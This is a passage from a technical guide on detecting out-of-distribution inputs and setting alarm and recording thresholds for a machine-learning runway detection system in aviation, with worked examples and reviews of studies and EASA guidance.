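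score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

This detector needs no access to the runway model. It stores the parameters of a second network and runs that network on every frame, so it may double the computing load.

Averaging the squared error over the whole image can hide a small but important object. Suppose the arrows cover 200 pixels of a 512-by-512 grey image, and the copy omits them, leaving an error of 100 brightness levels at each of those pixels. If the copy is off by about 10 levels elsewhere, the score would be about 100 without the arrows, and they raise it by only 200 × 100² / 262,144, or about 8. Changing the background from grass to a town could easily affect the score more. Averaging over small patches instead makes the missing arrows easier to detect, because a 16-by-16 patch half covered by an arrow would score about 5,000.

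An unfamiliar input can also have a low reconstruction error because it is simple. Fog removes detail, and a nearly uniform grey image is easy to reconstruct even if the training set contains no fog.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. Training should make their answers similar where data are plentiful, but nothing forces them to agree where data are sparse. Balduzzi and colleagues used four networks with the same architecture and different random starting values. Each network received a 128-by-128 crop around the runway and returned six numbers describing the runway's outline, such as the distance to the threshold in pixels. Each also estimated the variance of its own errors.

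For one output, the calculation is

total variance = average of the four estimated variances + variance of the four predictions around their mean.

With made-up predictions of the threshold distance, this gives:

| Frame | Predictions (pixels) | Mean | Average estimated variance | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40, 41, 39, 40 | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 30, 45, 52, 33 | 40 | 1 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

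The combined answer is 40 pixels for both frames, and the networks' own estimates give no warning. Only the comparison does.

The real system has six outputs in different units, so Balduzzi and colleagues divided the variances and covariances by typical values from training. They then calculated a matrix norm, which gives a single score for the overall size of the result. Because the score includes the networks' own uncertainty estimates, fog can raise it even when the training set contains plenty of fog. They mention using only the disagreement between the networks as an alternative.

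The four networks have about 9 million parameters in total, or 36 megabytes, and all four must run on every frame. The main danger is that networks with the same architecture and training data may all make the same error, such as marking the parallel taxiway, and then their disagreement is close to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues compare using several networks with the older practice of writing dissimilar versions of the same software, where the applicant also has to justify the claim that the versions won't fail together.

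### Models that return corners or boxes

The softmax and energy scores need classes, so they don't apply directly to corner positions. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a class confidence. That number concerns whether the box contains a runway and doesn't measure whether its edges are in the right place. If the detector misses the runway, there is no box to score. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using a rough position from other sensors and the runway database to determine whether a runway could be in view.

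Distances still work, but features averaged over a whole frame mostly describe sky and grass. A detector for the runway model should therefore use features from around the corners or inside the box.

A predicted position also does not include a measure of uncertainty. If training minimises the squared error, the model tends to return the average of the plausible answers. On the repaired runway, it might place the corners between the old and new thresholds, where there is no line. Developers can have the model estimate its own variance, but they must check its estimates against labelled images.

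Balduzzi and colleagues made this check by applying the Mahalanobis formula to the errors in the six outputs rather than to features. If the estimated variances are right, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, whose mean is 6. The ensemble's distances were too small, so it overestimated its uncertainty. This test requires the true runway outline and should be run on the ground. An applicant who reports "Mahalanobis distances" should say whether they were calculated from features or from output errors.

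### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around the model's answer and guarantees how often the margin will contain the truth. It works with any model and needs a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled images that played no part in training. For a runway box, the steps are:

1. On each of the *n* calibration images, measure how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on the worst side.
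2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate *α* and take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In flight, extend every side of the predicted box by *q*.

The extended box then contains the true one with probability at least 1 − *α* if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration images and *α* = 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If *q* is 3 pixels, the software extends the box by 3 pixels on every side.

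*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to runway boxes from two object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, with a risk level the user sets. It also introduces Conformal mean Average Precision, which aligns the usual measure of detection performance with the conformal guarantee.

Stricter failure rates require more images. With 99 images and *α* = 0.1%, the required position is 100, but the list has only 99 errors. That rate needs at least 999 images, and a rate of one in a million needs 999,999. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million frames would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, at six frames a second, and that labelling them would take 20 professionals about six weeks. Those frames would not be a million independent trials, because the network's errors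 in the same project stayed correlated for about three seconds. The 46 hours therefore contain only about 55,000 uncorrelated moments.

Like a measured error rate, the conformal guarantee is an average over all images, so the failure rate in low sun can be much higher. The margin is also the same for every frame unless the developers scale it, for example by dividing each calibration error by the model's estimated standard deviation for that image, then multiplying the resulting margin by the estimate for each new frame in flight. The guarantee does not hold for out-of-distribution inputs, so the aircraft still needs a detector to establish that the image is familiar.

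The same ranking idea can, however, convert any detector's score into a more meaningful number. If *m* of the *n* calibration images have a score at least as high as the new frame's, then

*p*-value = (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

A *p*-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of familiar frames look at least as odd as this one. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes this for the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, which generates several slightly different codes for each input. A test called a martingale combines the *p*-values over time. One common version multiplies a running total by 0.5/√*p* at each frame. Five frames in a row with *p* = 0.04 raise the total almost a hundredfold, though none of them is remarkable alone. Developers have to allow for the similarity between successive frames of an approach, which can make the total rise too quickly.

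### What EASA and Daedalean proposed

EASA and Daedalean published their first report on neural network assurance, CoDANN, in March 2020. The follow-up, CoDANN II, came from a project that ended in May 2021. The reports describe two ways to check that inputs in service match the distribution assumed in development. The first is to compare operating conditions with a list of explicit parameters, like those in an operational design domain (ODD). The second is to add a "distribution discriminator", a component that uses the image itself to determine whether it belongs to the expected distribution.

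The proposal doesn't prescribe a technique, so the discriminator could be any of the detectors above, provided the developer sets requirements for it in advance and verifies that it meets them. Cima and colleagues expect a discriminator to be harder to interpret than a list of parameters, but more powerful and less subject to human bias.

One out-of-distribution detector, for a system that spots other aircraft in camera images, combines three layers. Conventional statistical tests check the operating parameters. Image quality metrics, such as brightness, contrast and entropy, check the whole camera image and parts of it. A discriminator looks for whatever these checks miss. The applicant then has to estimate the probability that an out-of-distribution image still goes undetected.

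Cima and colleagues caution that correcting a dark image before the checks can bring its average brightness to normal but can't restore detail the camera failed to capture. The amount of correction should therefore also be monitored.

Cima and colleagues also reject the idea that a good monitor justifies approving the network less rigorously. An industry standard for drones, ASTM F3269-17, describes an architecture in which a trusted monitor switches from an untrusted complex function to a simple, safe one. They object that a safe alternative may not exist. An automated taxiing system can stop the aircraft, for example, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous. They also argue that recognising an unsafe situation can be as hard as the original task, and that even a perfect monitor only reveals how often the function fails, without making it work. They propose giving the network, the tracking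 software and the out-of-distribution monitor a high assurance level together.

The objection about the safe alternative is strongest for an aircraft that lands itself, and weaker for the invented fleet because its system only advises the crew. The objection about difficulty applies to both, because a detector that could recognise every misleading runway image would have to be nearly as capable as the runway model.

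### Checking the model's internal representation

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford propose a detector that checks whether the model has found the parts of the picture it needs. They present it as a way to meet EASA's guidance on a system's internal representation of the situation, for which they saw no established monitor.

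They built their own runway model on DINOv2-S, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes features for each one. Here a 224-by-224 image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of patches, with 384 features per patch. For each runway corner, the last layer weights every patch and takes the weighted average of the patch centres' positions. This layer has only about 1,500 parameters, too few for complicated calculations, so the patch features must already contain nearly everything needed to find the runway.

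The images came from LARDv2, a public collection of runway approaches drawn from the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. The team cropped every image so that it contained the runway. Where an airport had parallel runways, a small coloured square in the image indicated which one to mark. On the test images, the median corner error was 1.9 pixels. The mean was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because a minority of difficult images had much larger errors.

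The team next looked for recurring components in the features. The K-SVD algorithm produced a dictionary of 512 "atoms", each a fixed pattern of 384 numbers, and approximated every patch by a weighted sum of at most eight atoms. These approximations kept over 90% of the variance in the features.

The team measured how often each atom was active in each of the four image sources, to separate atoms that describe the runway from atoms that describe the look of a particular source. They then calculated each atom's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its four rates divided by their mean. An atom active in 2% of patches from every source has a coefficient of 0, while one active in 8% of X-Plane patches and nowhere else has a coefficient of about 1.7. The team labelled atoms with coefficients below the median "contentful" and those above it "stylistic". In the examples they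 inspected, contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, and stylistic atoms responded to textures and rendering faults.

About 82% of the last layer's reliance fell on contentful atoms. This is evidence that the model mostly uses relevant structure, though the abstract's "almost all" somewhat overstates the share. The share is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a version trained without DINOv2's initial parameters had almost the same share, 80%, but a median error of 3.2 pixels.

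The monitor itself condenses the patches that most influenced the corners into one list of features and finds which atoms are active in it. With *a*ⱼ = 1 for an active atom and 0 otherwise, it calculates

probability that the image is in scope = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*b* + Σ *β*ⱼ*a*ⱼ)]).

The fitting procedure keeps *b* at or below zero, so an image counts as out of scope until enough atoms are active. It also keeps every weight *β*ⱼ at or above zero, and a penalty sets most of them to zero. If *b* were −3 and three atoms had weights of 2, 2 and 1.5, the probability that the image is in scope would be 5% with none of them active and 92% with all three active.

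For the benchmark, the team compared crops that contained the runway with crops from the same collection that left all four corners outside the picture. They fitted the monitor on 70% of the crops and tested it on the rest. The monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them contentful, and reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means that 96% of the time it gave a randomly chosen runway crop a higher probability than a randomly chosen crop without corners.

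The result shows that a few dozen atoms can reveal whether the corners are in the picture. The benchmark contained no moved thresholds, unusual markings or dirty lenses, so it didn't test whether the monitor can recognise a strange runway. Valentin and colleagues also built the dictionary from features of the test images, so the evaluation crops were not entirely new to the method. They acknowledge that the four sources may share a property such as clear skies, and atoms that respond to it would then look as if they represent content. They also note that they studied only one task and one architecture.

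Their term for a flagged image, "out-of-model-scope", is also narrower than usual, because an image can contain every expected atom and still lead to a wrong answer, as the parallel taxiway might. Dario and colleagues use the term in its usual sense.

Valentin and colleagues say their monitor complements Mahalanobis distances and ensembles rather than replacing them. Those methods flag a statistically unusual frame, while the monitor also identifies which expected atoms are missing. That could help a reviewer on the ground, who would otherwise have only a high score to work from. Combining the methods could also help because no weight in the monitor's formula is negative, so an additional object can't lower the probability unless it displaces one of the usual atoms. The monitor could therefore accept a runway with unfamiliar arrows, which a distance-based detector might flag. But the team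 did not run a distance or ensemble detector on the same crops, so only argument supports the claim that the methods complement each other. Testing it would require counting the bad frames that each method catches and the other misses.

### Choosing a detector

The runway model returns corners, which rules out the softmax and energy scores. If its supplier gives access to the features, the Mahalanobis distance is a sensible first choice for the invented fleet because it needs little memory and computing. But it can miss anything the features don't capture, and a hardware fault that corrupts the features may corrupt the score too. Image quality metrics or an autoencoder would add a check that doesn't depend on the model, and they are the main options if the supplier doesn't give access.

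Iqbal's doctoral thesis proposes "early exit" techniques for avionics with very limited computing power or energy. These place checks at several layers of the network, so that the system can identify an unfamiliar input before the last layer runs.

The figures in the table are based on the assumptions given at the start of the section. Only tests on relevant images can show which detector works best for a particular model.

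| Detector | Suitable inputs and outputs | Access to the model | Memory and computing | Independence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality metrics | Images | None | A few limits, one pass over the pixels | High |
| Maximum softmax probability | Any input, class labels only | Class probabilities | Practically none | None |
| Energy score | Any input, class labels only | Logits | Practically none | None |
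| Mahalanobis distance | A few sensor values, or images through their features | Features, for images | 0.3 MB, 150,000 multiplications per frame | Low with features, high with sensor values |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The same, including data in several clusters | Features, for images | 154 MB, 38 million multiplications per frame | Low with features, high with sensor values |
| Reconstruction error | Images and other sensor data | None | A second network | High, but often the same training data |
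| Ensemble disagreement | Any input, with labels, corners or boxes | Outputs, and the means to train several copies | Several networks, 36 MB for Daedalean's four | Partial, because the copies share data and design |
| Atom check (Valentin and colleagues) | Images, in a vision transformer | Patch features and last-layer weights | 0.8 MB, about 1.6 million multiplications per frame | Low |

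## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a chosen threshold. A poor choice of threshold can make the detector useless. Choosing one requires labelled test images and a decision about which inputs should trigger an alarm. The choice also depends on the consequences of false and missed alarms on the aircraft.

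### Measures of a detector's errors

Suppose a team tests a monitor on 10,000 acceptable frames and 500 unacceptable ones. The monitor flags 10 of the acceptable frames and misses 100 of the unacceptable ones. Its false alarm rate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, and its miss rate is 100/500, or 20%. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate, so either rate means little on its own.

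Researchers often use measures that don't depend on a particular threshold. The most common is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random unacceptable input above a random acceptable one, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Another measure is the false alarm rate when the threshold is just low enough for the detector to flag 95% of the unacceptable inputs.

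Two made-up detectors show how these measures can mislead. Detector A scores 92% of the unacceptable frames above every acceptable frame, but scatters the other 8% at random among the acceptable ones. Detector B scores every unacceptable frame above 96% of the acceptable frames, but gives the other 4% of acceptable frames, perhaps pictures of wet runways, the highest scores of all.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
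|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 37.5% | 4% |
| Miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.1% | 8% | 100% |

If the aircraft's false alarm rate can be no higher than 0.1%, detector B is useless, even though it has the same AUROC as the other detector and a lower false alarm rate when both detect 95% of out-of-distribution inputs. The figures that matter on an aircraft are the false alarm and miss rates at the threshold that will be used.

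The rarity of real events also affects what share of alarms are genuine. Suppose the invented fleet's monitor misses 10% of out-of-distribution events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other approaches. In a year of 73,000 approaches, it would detect 66 of the 73 expected events and raise 729 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be genuine.

### The runway study of April 2026

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on the task of finding runways in camera images. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Using different runways kept near-copies of the training images out of the test. A predicted box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2%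 of the test images.

The team ran three monitors in series:

- The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude, six values in all, were within the declared ranges.
- The OOD (out-of-distribution) monitor checked brightness, saturation, entropy and the share of edge pixels, the same properties that DLR calculated in its drone test.
- The OMS (out-of-model-scope) monitor compared values from late in the network with ranges, or "boxes", that enclosed the values from correct detections in training.

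For the results, the team adapted measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, had introduced. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong output. Residual hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong output, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one. With all three monitors, these were 9.7%, 10.5% and 31.1%. Dividing the residual hazard by 0.202 gives the miss rate, and dividing the availability cost by 0.798 gives the false alarm rate:

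| Monitors in use | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected one image in five at random would have a miss rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than this at finding the model's errors, but the OMS monitor was clearly better. Adding the ODD and OOD monitors to the OMS monitor made the system reject about 30% more of the images, but lowered the share of errors among accepted images only from 18.1% to 17.7%.

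Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. The monitors did mostly catch different errors, but so would three statistically independent filters with the same individual detection rates. Together, those filters would catch about 51% of the errors, and the real monitors caught 48%.

A further experiment provides better evidence that the monitors have different strengths. The team corrupted the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels. The OOD monitor reacted strongly to most of these. Under medium defocus blur it rejected every image, and so caught every model error. In medium fog it rejected 76% of the wrong outputs and 79% of the correct ones. The OMS monitor was much less sensitive. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong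 on 82% of images, and the OMS monitor caught only 6% of those errors.

The OOD result also shows that a threshold can transfer poorly to new runways. The team set limits for each of four image properties at an extreme of the training data, such as the outermost 1%. Even if the limits cut off 1% at both ends of every property, they should flag at most about 8% of images like those in training. They flagged 19% of the uncorrupted images of new runways.

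Dario and colleagues say the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so more sophisticated ones may well do better. They also judged each image separately, so the study doesn't show what share of landing approaches would have a false alarm.

### An earlier test on emergency landings

A monitor's error rates don't show what happens after it rejects something. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) measured this in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* for a drone that has to land in a city after a failure. The drone's model labels each part of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, then ranks possible landing sites. The monitor checks the sites from best to worst until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

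The test used 70 city images from a height of about 50 metres, first unchanged and then with five kinds of disturbance. Each site received a hazard score between 0 and 1, based on hand-labelled maps. The monitor's benefit was the average drop in the chosen site's hazard score, compared with that of the site the system would have chosen without the monitor.

The basic monitor ran the model again on a full-resolution picture of the site. A stricter version also rejected sites where the model hesitated between a safe and an unsafe label, and estimated its uncertainty from ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. With shifted pixels, a simulated camera fault, the results were:

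| Monitor | Unsafe sites missed | Safe sites rejected | Drop in hazard score | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 | 2 seconds |
| Strict | 17.9% | 26.7% | 0.053 | 42 seconds |

The strict monitor missed fewer unsafe sites than the basic one but added less than half as much safety. A monitor that rejects too many good sites can send the drone to a worse one or leave it with no option but the parachute. Stricter monitors usually helped less than the basic one, although one of them helped more on overexposed images. With only 70 images, small differences between monitors may be due to chance, but the test shows why a low miss rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a monitor.

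*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends evaluating monitors within the whole system. Testers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the failures it prevented and the times it intervened needlessly. For the runway system, a team could replay recorded approaches, including some with artificial faults, and compare the guidance produced with and without the monitor.

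### Errors or novelty

The word "unacceptable" in the definition of the miss rate can refer to frames that differ from the training data or to frames that the model gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues for counting the model's errors, because a monitor is meant to stop errors before they spread through the system.

One of their arguments is that novelty has no clear boundary. They brightened a set of small photographs in three steps, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the pictures determines at which step they become out of distribution, but the model's label for each picture is either correct or incorrect.

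They also measured how many of a model's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They tested 54 scenarios, combining three image collections, nine kinds of unfamiliar data for each collection, and two networks. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those. Even when the unfamiliar images showed object classes the model had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also made errors on familiar images. The detector did worse with altered images and deliberate attacks. When they compared six real monitors, the ranking by novelty detection differed from the ranking by error detection.

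The 7% figure depends on the mix of images, and a realistic mix makes the objection stronger. Suppose a model errs on 7% of familiar images and on all novel ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, a perfect novelty detector catches 100 of every 107 errors, or 93%. If only 1 image in 1,000 is novel, the same detector catches about 1.4% of errors, because nearly all errors are then on familiar images.

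Nobody can label errors in flight, because the true position of the runway corners is unknown. This only partly answers the objection, because Guérin and colleagues want developers to test the monitor on labelled images beforehand, which a runway team can do. However, those images contain only conditions that somebody thought to collect. For an airport with unfamiliar markings, there may be no measured errors until aircraft have flown there.

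A stronger reply is that the approval relies on an error rate the designer measured on data that are supposed to represent the ODD. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, likewise uses the ODD and the trained model as the two main bases for judging whether data are complete and representative. An unfamiliar frame lies outside the evidence for that error rate, even if the model gets the frame right. If the model marks the corners correctly on 20 independent approaches to a moved runway threshold, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

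The fog images in the April 2026 study show the disagreement. By the error standard, the OOD monitor performed badly in medium fog because it rejected 79% of the correct outputs. But the study's ODD allowed only clear daylight, so an assessor would say the monitor was right to reject them.

The two standards suit different decisions. An alarm that takes guidance away from the crew should prevent errors, so the designer should test it against errors. A record for later review should show where the assumptions behind the approval no longer hold, so novelty is the better standard for it. Guérin and colleagues concede a similar point, that the rate of out-of-distribution data over consecutive inputs could reveal a drop in performance.

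For either purpose, they also suggest fitting the monitor only to training images that the model gets right. Developers usually fit it to all the training data. Leaving out the images that the model got wrong raised the average share of errors that one monitor detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct. For the runway model, this would mean calculating the Mahalanobis mean and covariance only from frames on which the predicted corners were accurate.

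### Choosing a threshold before the threat is known

Developers can set a threshold by trying every value on a set of labelled images and keeping the best. The result depends on which images they include. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of assembling this set for 24 combinations of monitor, network and image collection. One set contained only familiar images. The other three added examples of the threat used in the later test, examples of eight other threats, or both.

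Thresholds worked best when the developers had examples of the threat itself, which they seldom have for the surprises that a monitor exists to catch. Adding a broad mixture of other threats didn't make up for this. When the threat was unknown, the better choice was to use familiar images alone and maximise the "g-mean", which is

g-mean = √[(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)].

The conventional threshold, which accepts 95% of correct outputs, did worse on balanced measures than one chosen this way. It would also raise far too many false alarms in the runway system, because a 5% false alarm rate means 30 flagged frames in an ordinary approach.

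The g-mean is also a poor final criterion for an aircraft, because it weights the miss rate and the false alarm rate equally. A miss rate of 10% with a false alarm rate of 10% gives a g-mean of 0.90, and so does a miss rate of 19% with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The first combination would flag 60 frames per ordinary approach, and the second would flag 0.6.

Dang and colleagues used image classifiers in their experiments, so the exact results may not carry over to a model that returns corners. Their main finding still suggests that a team that sets its threshold with images of dirty lenses and low sun should measure the miss rate on a different kind of image, such as images of moved markings. An assessor should ask which test images influenced the threshold, because a miss rate measured on those images is likely to be too low.

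### From frames to approaches

The invented runway system processes 600 frames per approach, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would produce an average of 600 × 0.001, or 0.6, false alarms per approach. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during an approach would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45%. At that rate, crews across the fleet would see false alarms on about 90 approaches a day.

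One remedy is to ignore brief alarms. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue in *Monitoring of AI Models* that a single wrong output shouldn't lead directly to a hazardous event in a well-designed system, because designers have removed single points of failure. A persistent failure is more dangerous because another fault is more likely to occur while it lasts. They therefore propose checking a window of recent data as well as the current moment, though they hadn't yet tested that part of their design.

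Suppose the runway system alerts the crew only when at least 8 of the last 10 frames exceed the threshold. If frames were independent, the chance of this in any given window of ten ordinary frames would be about

45 × 0.001⁸ = 4.5 × 10⁻²³,

where 45 is the number of ways to choose 8 frames out of 10. An approach has 591 such windows, so the chance per approach would be at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The fleet would wait some 500 trillion years for a false alert.

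No real monitor would achieve this, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. If a harmless patch of glare raises the score in one frame, it probably does so in the next frame too. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, which is 15 frames here. The effect of the rule depends on how the flagged frames cluster, even when the false alarm rate per frame is always 0.1%:

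| Pattern of false alarms | Approaches with a false alert under the 8-in-10 rule | False alerts per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | Practically none | Practically none |
| Runs of 15 frames | 4% | 2,900 |
| Runs of 60 frames | 1% | 730 |
| Whole approaches | 0.1% | 73 |

A supplier who reports only the rate per frame has therefore not shown how often crews will see a false alert. The team has to replay complete ordinary approaches through the monitor, with the 8-in-10 rule active, and count how many trigger an alert.

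The rule also delays the alert, because the eighth flagged frame comes at least 1.4 seconds after the first. The aircraft flies nearly 90 metres in that time. The rule may also miss short events. If the detector flags each bad frame with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, an event lasting ten frames triggers the alert only 38% of the time. The miss rate therefore needs to be measured per event, with the same rule in place.

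Other landing systems provide precedents for counting whole approaches. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a runway detector from Xwing, a developer of autonomous cargo aircraft. Their illustrative hazard analysis allows the detector to miss the runway on 1 approach in 10,000. They also avoid dividing images from the same landing between the training and test data. But they compare the requirement with an estimated chance of failure at a randomly drawn distance and glide angle. An approach passes through many distances, so that estimate isn't a failure rate per approach.

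EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATII.113 Flight path and speed control* concerns Category II approaches, which crews fly in poor visibility. One of the test methods requires at least 46 successful approaches and a record of any unsatisfactory ones. A system that succeeds on 95% of approaches would still complete 46 independent approaches without a failure about 9% of the time, so a run of 46 successes is reasonable evidence for a success rate of 95%, but not for one of 99.9%.

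As a rule of thumb for low rates, if there are no false alerts in *n* independent approaches, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1% would therefore take 300 approaches without a false alert, and showing one below 0.1% would take 3,000. The invented fleet flies 3,000 approaches in 15 days, so it could collect them with the alert disconnected from the cockpit. The sample should cover many runways and days, because forty approaches to one runway on the same sunny evening are not forty independent trials.

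### What an alarm triggers

The threshold also depends on the response. The runway system might discard the output for one frame, change to another source, alert the crew or call for a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. A simple calculation shows how the cost of a response affects the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the guidance is wrong, given the monitor's score. Let *M* be the harm that the response prevents if the guidance is wrong, and *F* the harm that it causes if the guidance is right. Responding is worthwhile when

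*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

With an invented value of 1,000 for *M*, the results might be:

| Response | Harm if unnecessary (*F*) | Respond when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the output for one frame | 1 | 0.1% |
| Change to another source | 10 | 1% |
| Alert the crew | 50 | 5% |
| Go around | 250 | 20% |

In practice, *M* also differs between responses. Discarding an output does little harm if conventional software can carry the last good position forward, but this helps for only a second or two. Switching to satellite positioning or the instrument landing system works for longer, provided the airport and aircraft have a suitable source and it hasn't failed for the same reason. If the fallback is poor, switching to it can do harm, as the parachute did in the drone test.

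An alert takes up the crew's attention at a busy moment. If only 8% of alerts are genuine, as in the earlier example, pilots may reasonably begin to discount even the correct ones, and the monitor then loses much of its value. A needless go-around burns fuel, disturbs other traffic and adds a demanding manoeuvre close to the ground.

EASA's specifications for Category II systems, which open with *CS AWO.B.CATII.101 Applicability*, allow at most 5% of approaches to end in a go-around below 500 feet because of the approach system's performance or reliability. EASA didn't write this limit for machine-learning monitors, and it covers every cause within the approach system, so a monitor's false alerts could use only part of it. With false alarms in runs of 15 frames, the invented fleet would have a false alert on 4% of approaches. About a third of the frames come from below 500 feet, so if each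 alert there led to a go-around, roughly 1.4% of approaches would end in one, more than a quarter of the limit.

To apply the formula, a team must use labelled landing approaches to convert scores into probabilities of error. A conformal *p*-value isn't such a probability, because it measures how unusual a frame is, not how likely the corners are to be wrong. For unfamiliar conditions, the probability will always be partly a judgement, and the designer should document it as one.

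### A lower threshold that only records

A needless record does far less harm than any needless response in the cockpit. It takes up some storage and a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the crew never sees it. By the same formula, the aircraft should start recording at a lower score than the one at which it alerts the crew.

The benefit can be large. Suppose each approach has one overall score, and the scores of ordinary approaches follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Approaches with an out-of-distribution event have a mean of 3 and the same spread. With 73 events a year, the invented fleet would get these results:

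| Threshold | False alarm rate per approach | Events detected per year | False alarms or needless records per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 34 | 73 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 55 | 729 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 67 | 3,646 |

Alerting crews at 3.09 and recording from 2.33 gives crews fewer alerts than a single threshold of 2.33 would, while reviewers receive 55 events, along with about two needless records a day. A single threshold of 3.09 would leave more than half the events unrecorded, and a single threshold of 2.33 would cause ten times as many false alerts.

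Frequent records also make a distribution shift easier to notice. The fleet makes 6,000 approaches in 30 days. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 6 ordinary approaches would exceed the alert threshold, and 12 or more would do so by chance in about 2% of months. At 1%, about 60 would exceed the recording threshold, and that number would almost never double by chance if approaches were independent. Even with some clustering, the larger count gives an earlier and more reliable warning.

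Reviewers also need records from below the alert threshold to judge whether that threshold is set well. If the aircraft saves only the approaches that triggered an alert, reviewers can count the false alarms but cannot find the misses. A lower threshold for saving records also captures events that came close to triggering an alert. It would still not capture a confident error with a low score, such as runway corners placed on a parallel taxiway. Finding those errors requires comparing the guidance with satellite data afterwards, or saving a random sample of approaches regardless of score.

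An assessor may worry that the recording threshold gives the designer an excuse to set the alert threshold too high. Having separate thresholds also means that, after an accident, investigators may find that the aircraft recorded a suspicious score without warning the crew. The designer should therefore justify the alert threshold as if the recording function didn't exist, and explain both values in the approval documents. Neither Guérin and colleagues nor Dario and colleagues tested separate thresholds, so only the arithmetic supports using them. A trial on recorded approaches could check that arithmetic before the system enters service.

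## What to record, and how to keep it usable

An aircraft that starts recording when a score passes a low threshold also needs instructions on what to save. A reviewer can't tell from a score of 2.71 alone whether the cause was a moved runway threshold, a dirty lens or a software fault. The other data the reviewer needs depend on the purpose of the review, and EASA describes three in Issue 02.

### Who uses the data, and for what

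The operator uses recordings to check that crews use the system safely and that any precautions the operator has taken are working. EASA makes this part of the operator's safety management system and gives flight data monitoring (FDM) as an example. FDM is the routine, non-punitive analysis of data from ordinary flights. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), European rules require it for commercial air transport aeroplanes above 27,000 kg and for some offshore helicopters. An airline with large aircraft therefore already has people and software for this work, while the operator of a small aircraft may have neither.

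The design approval holder uses recordings for continuous safety assessment, which checks whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold in service. This includes comparing conditions such as sun angle with the operational design domain (ODD).

Safety investigators use recordings to reconstruct an accident or serious incident. EASA considers only official investigations here, under Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization and Regulation (EU) 996/2010. These investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish individual responsibility.

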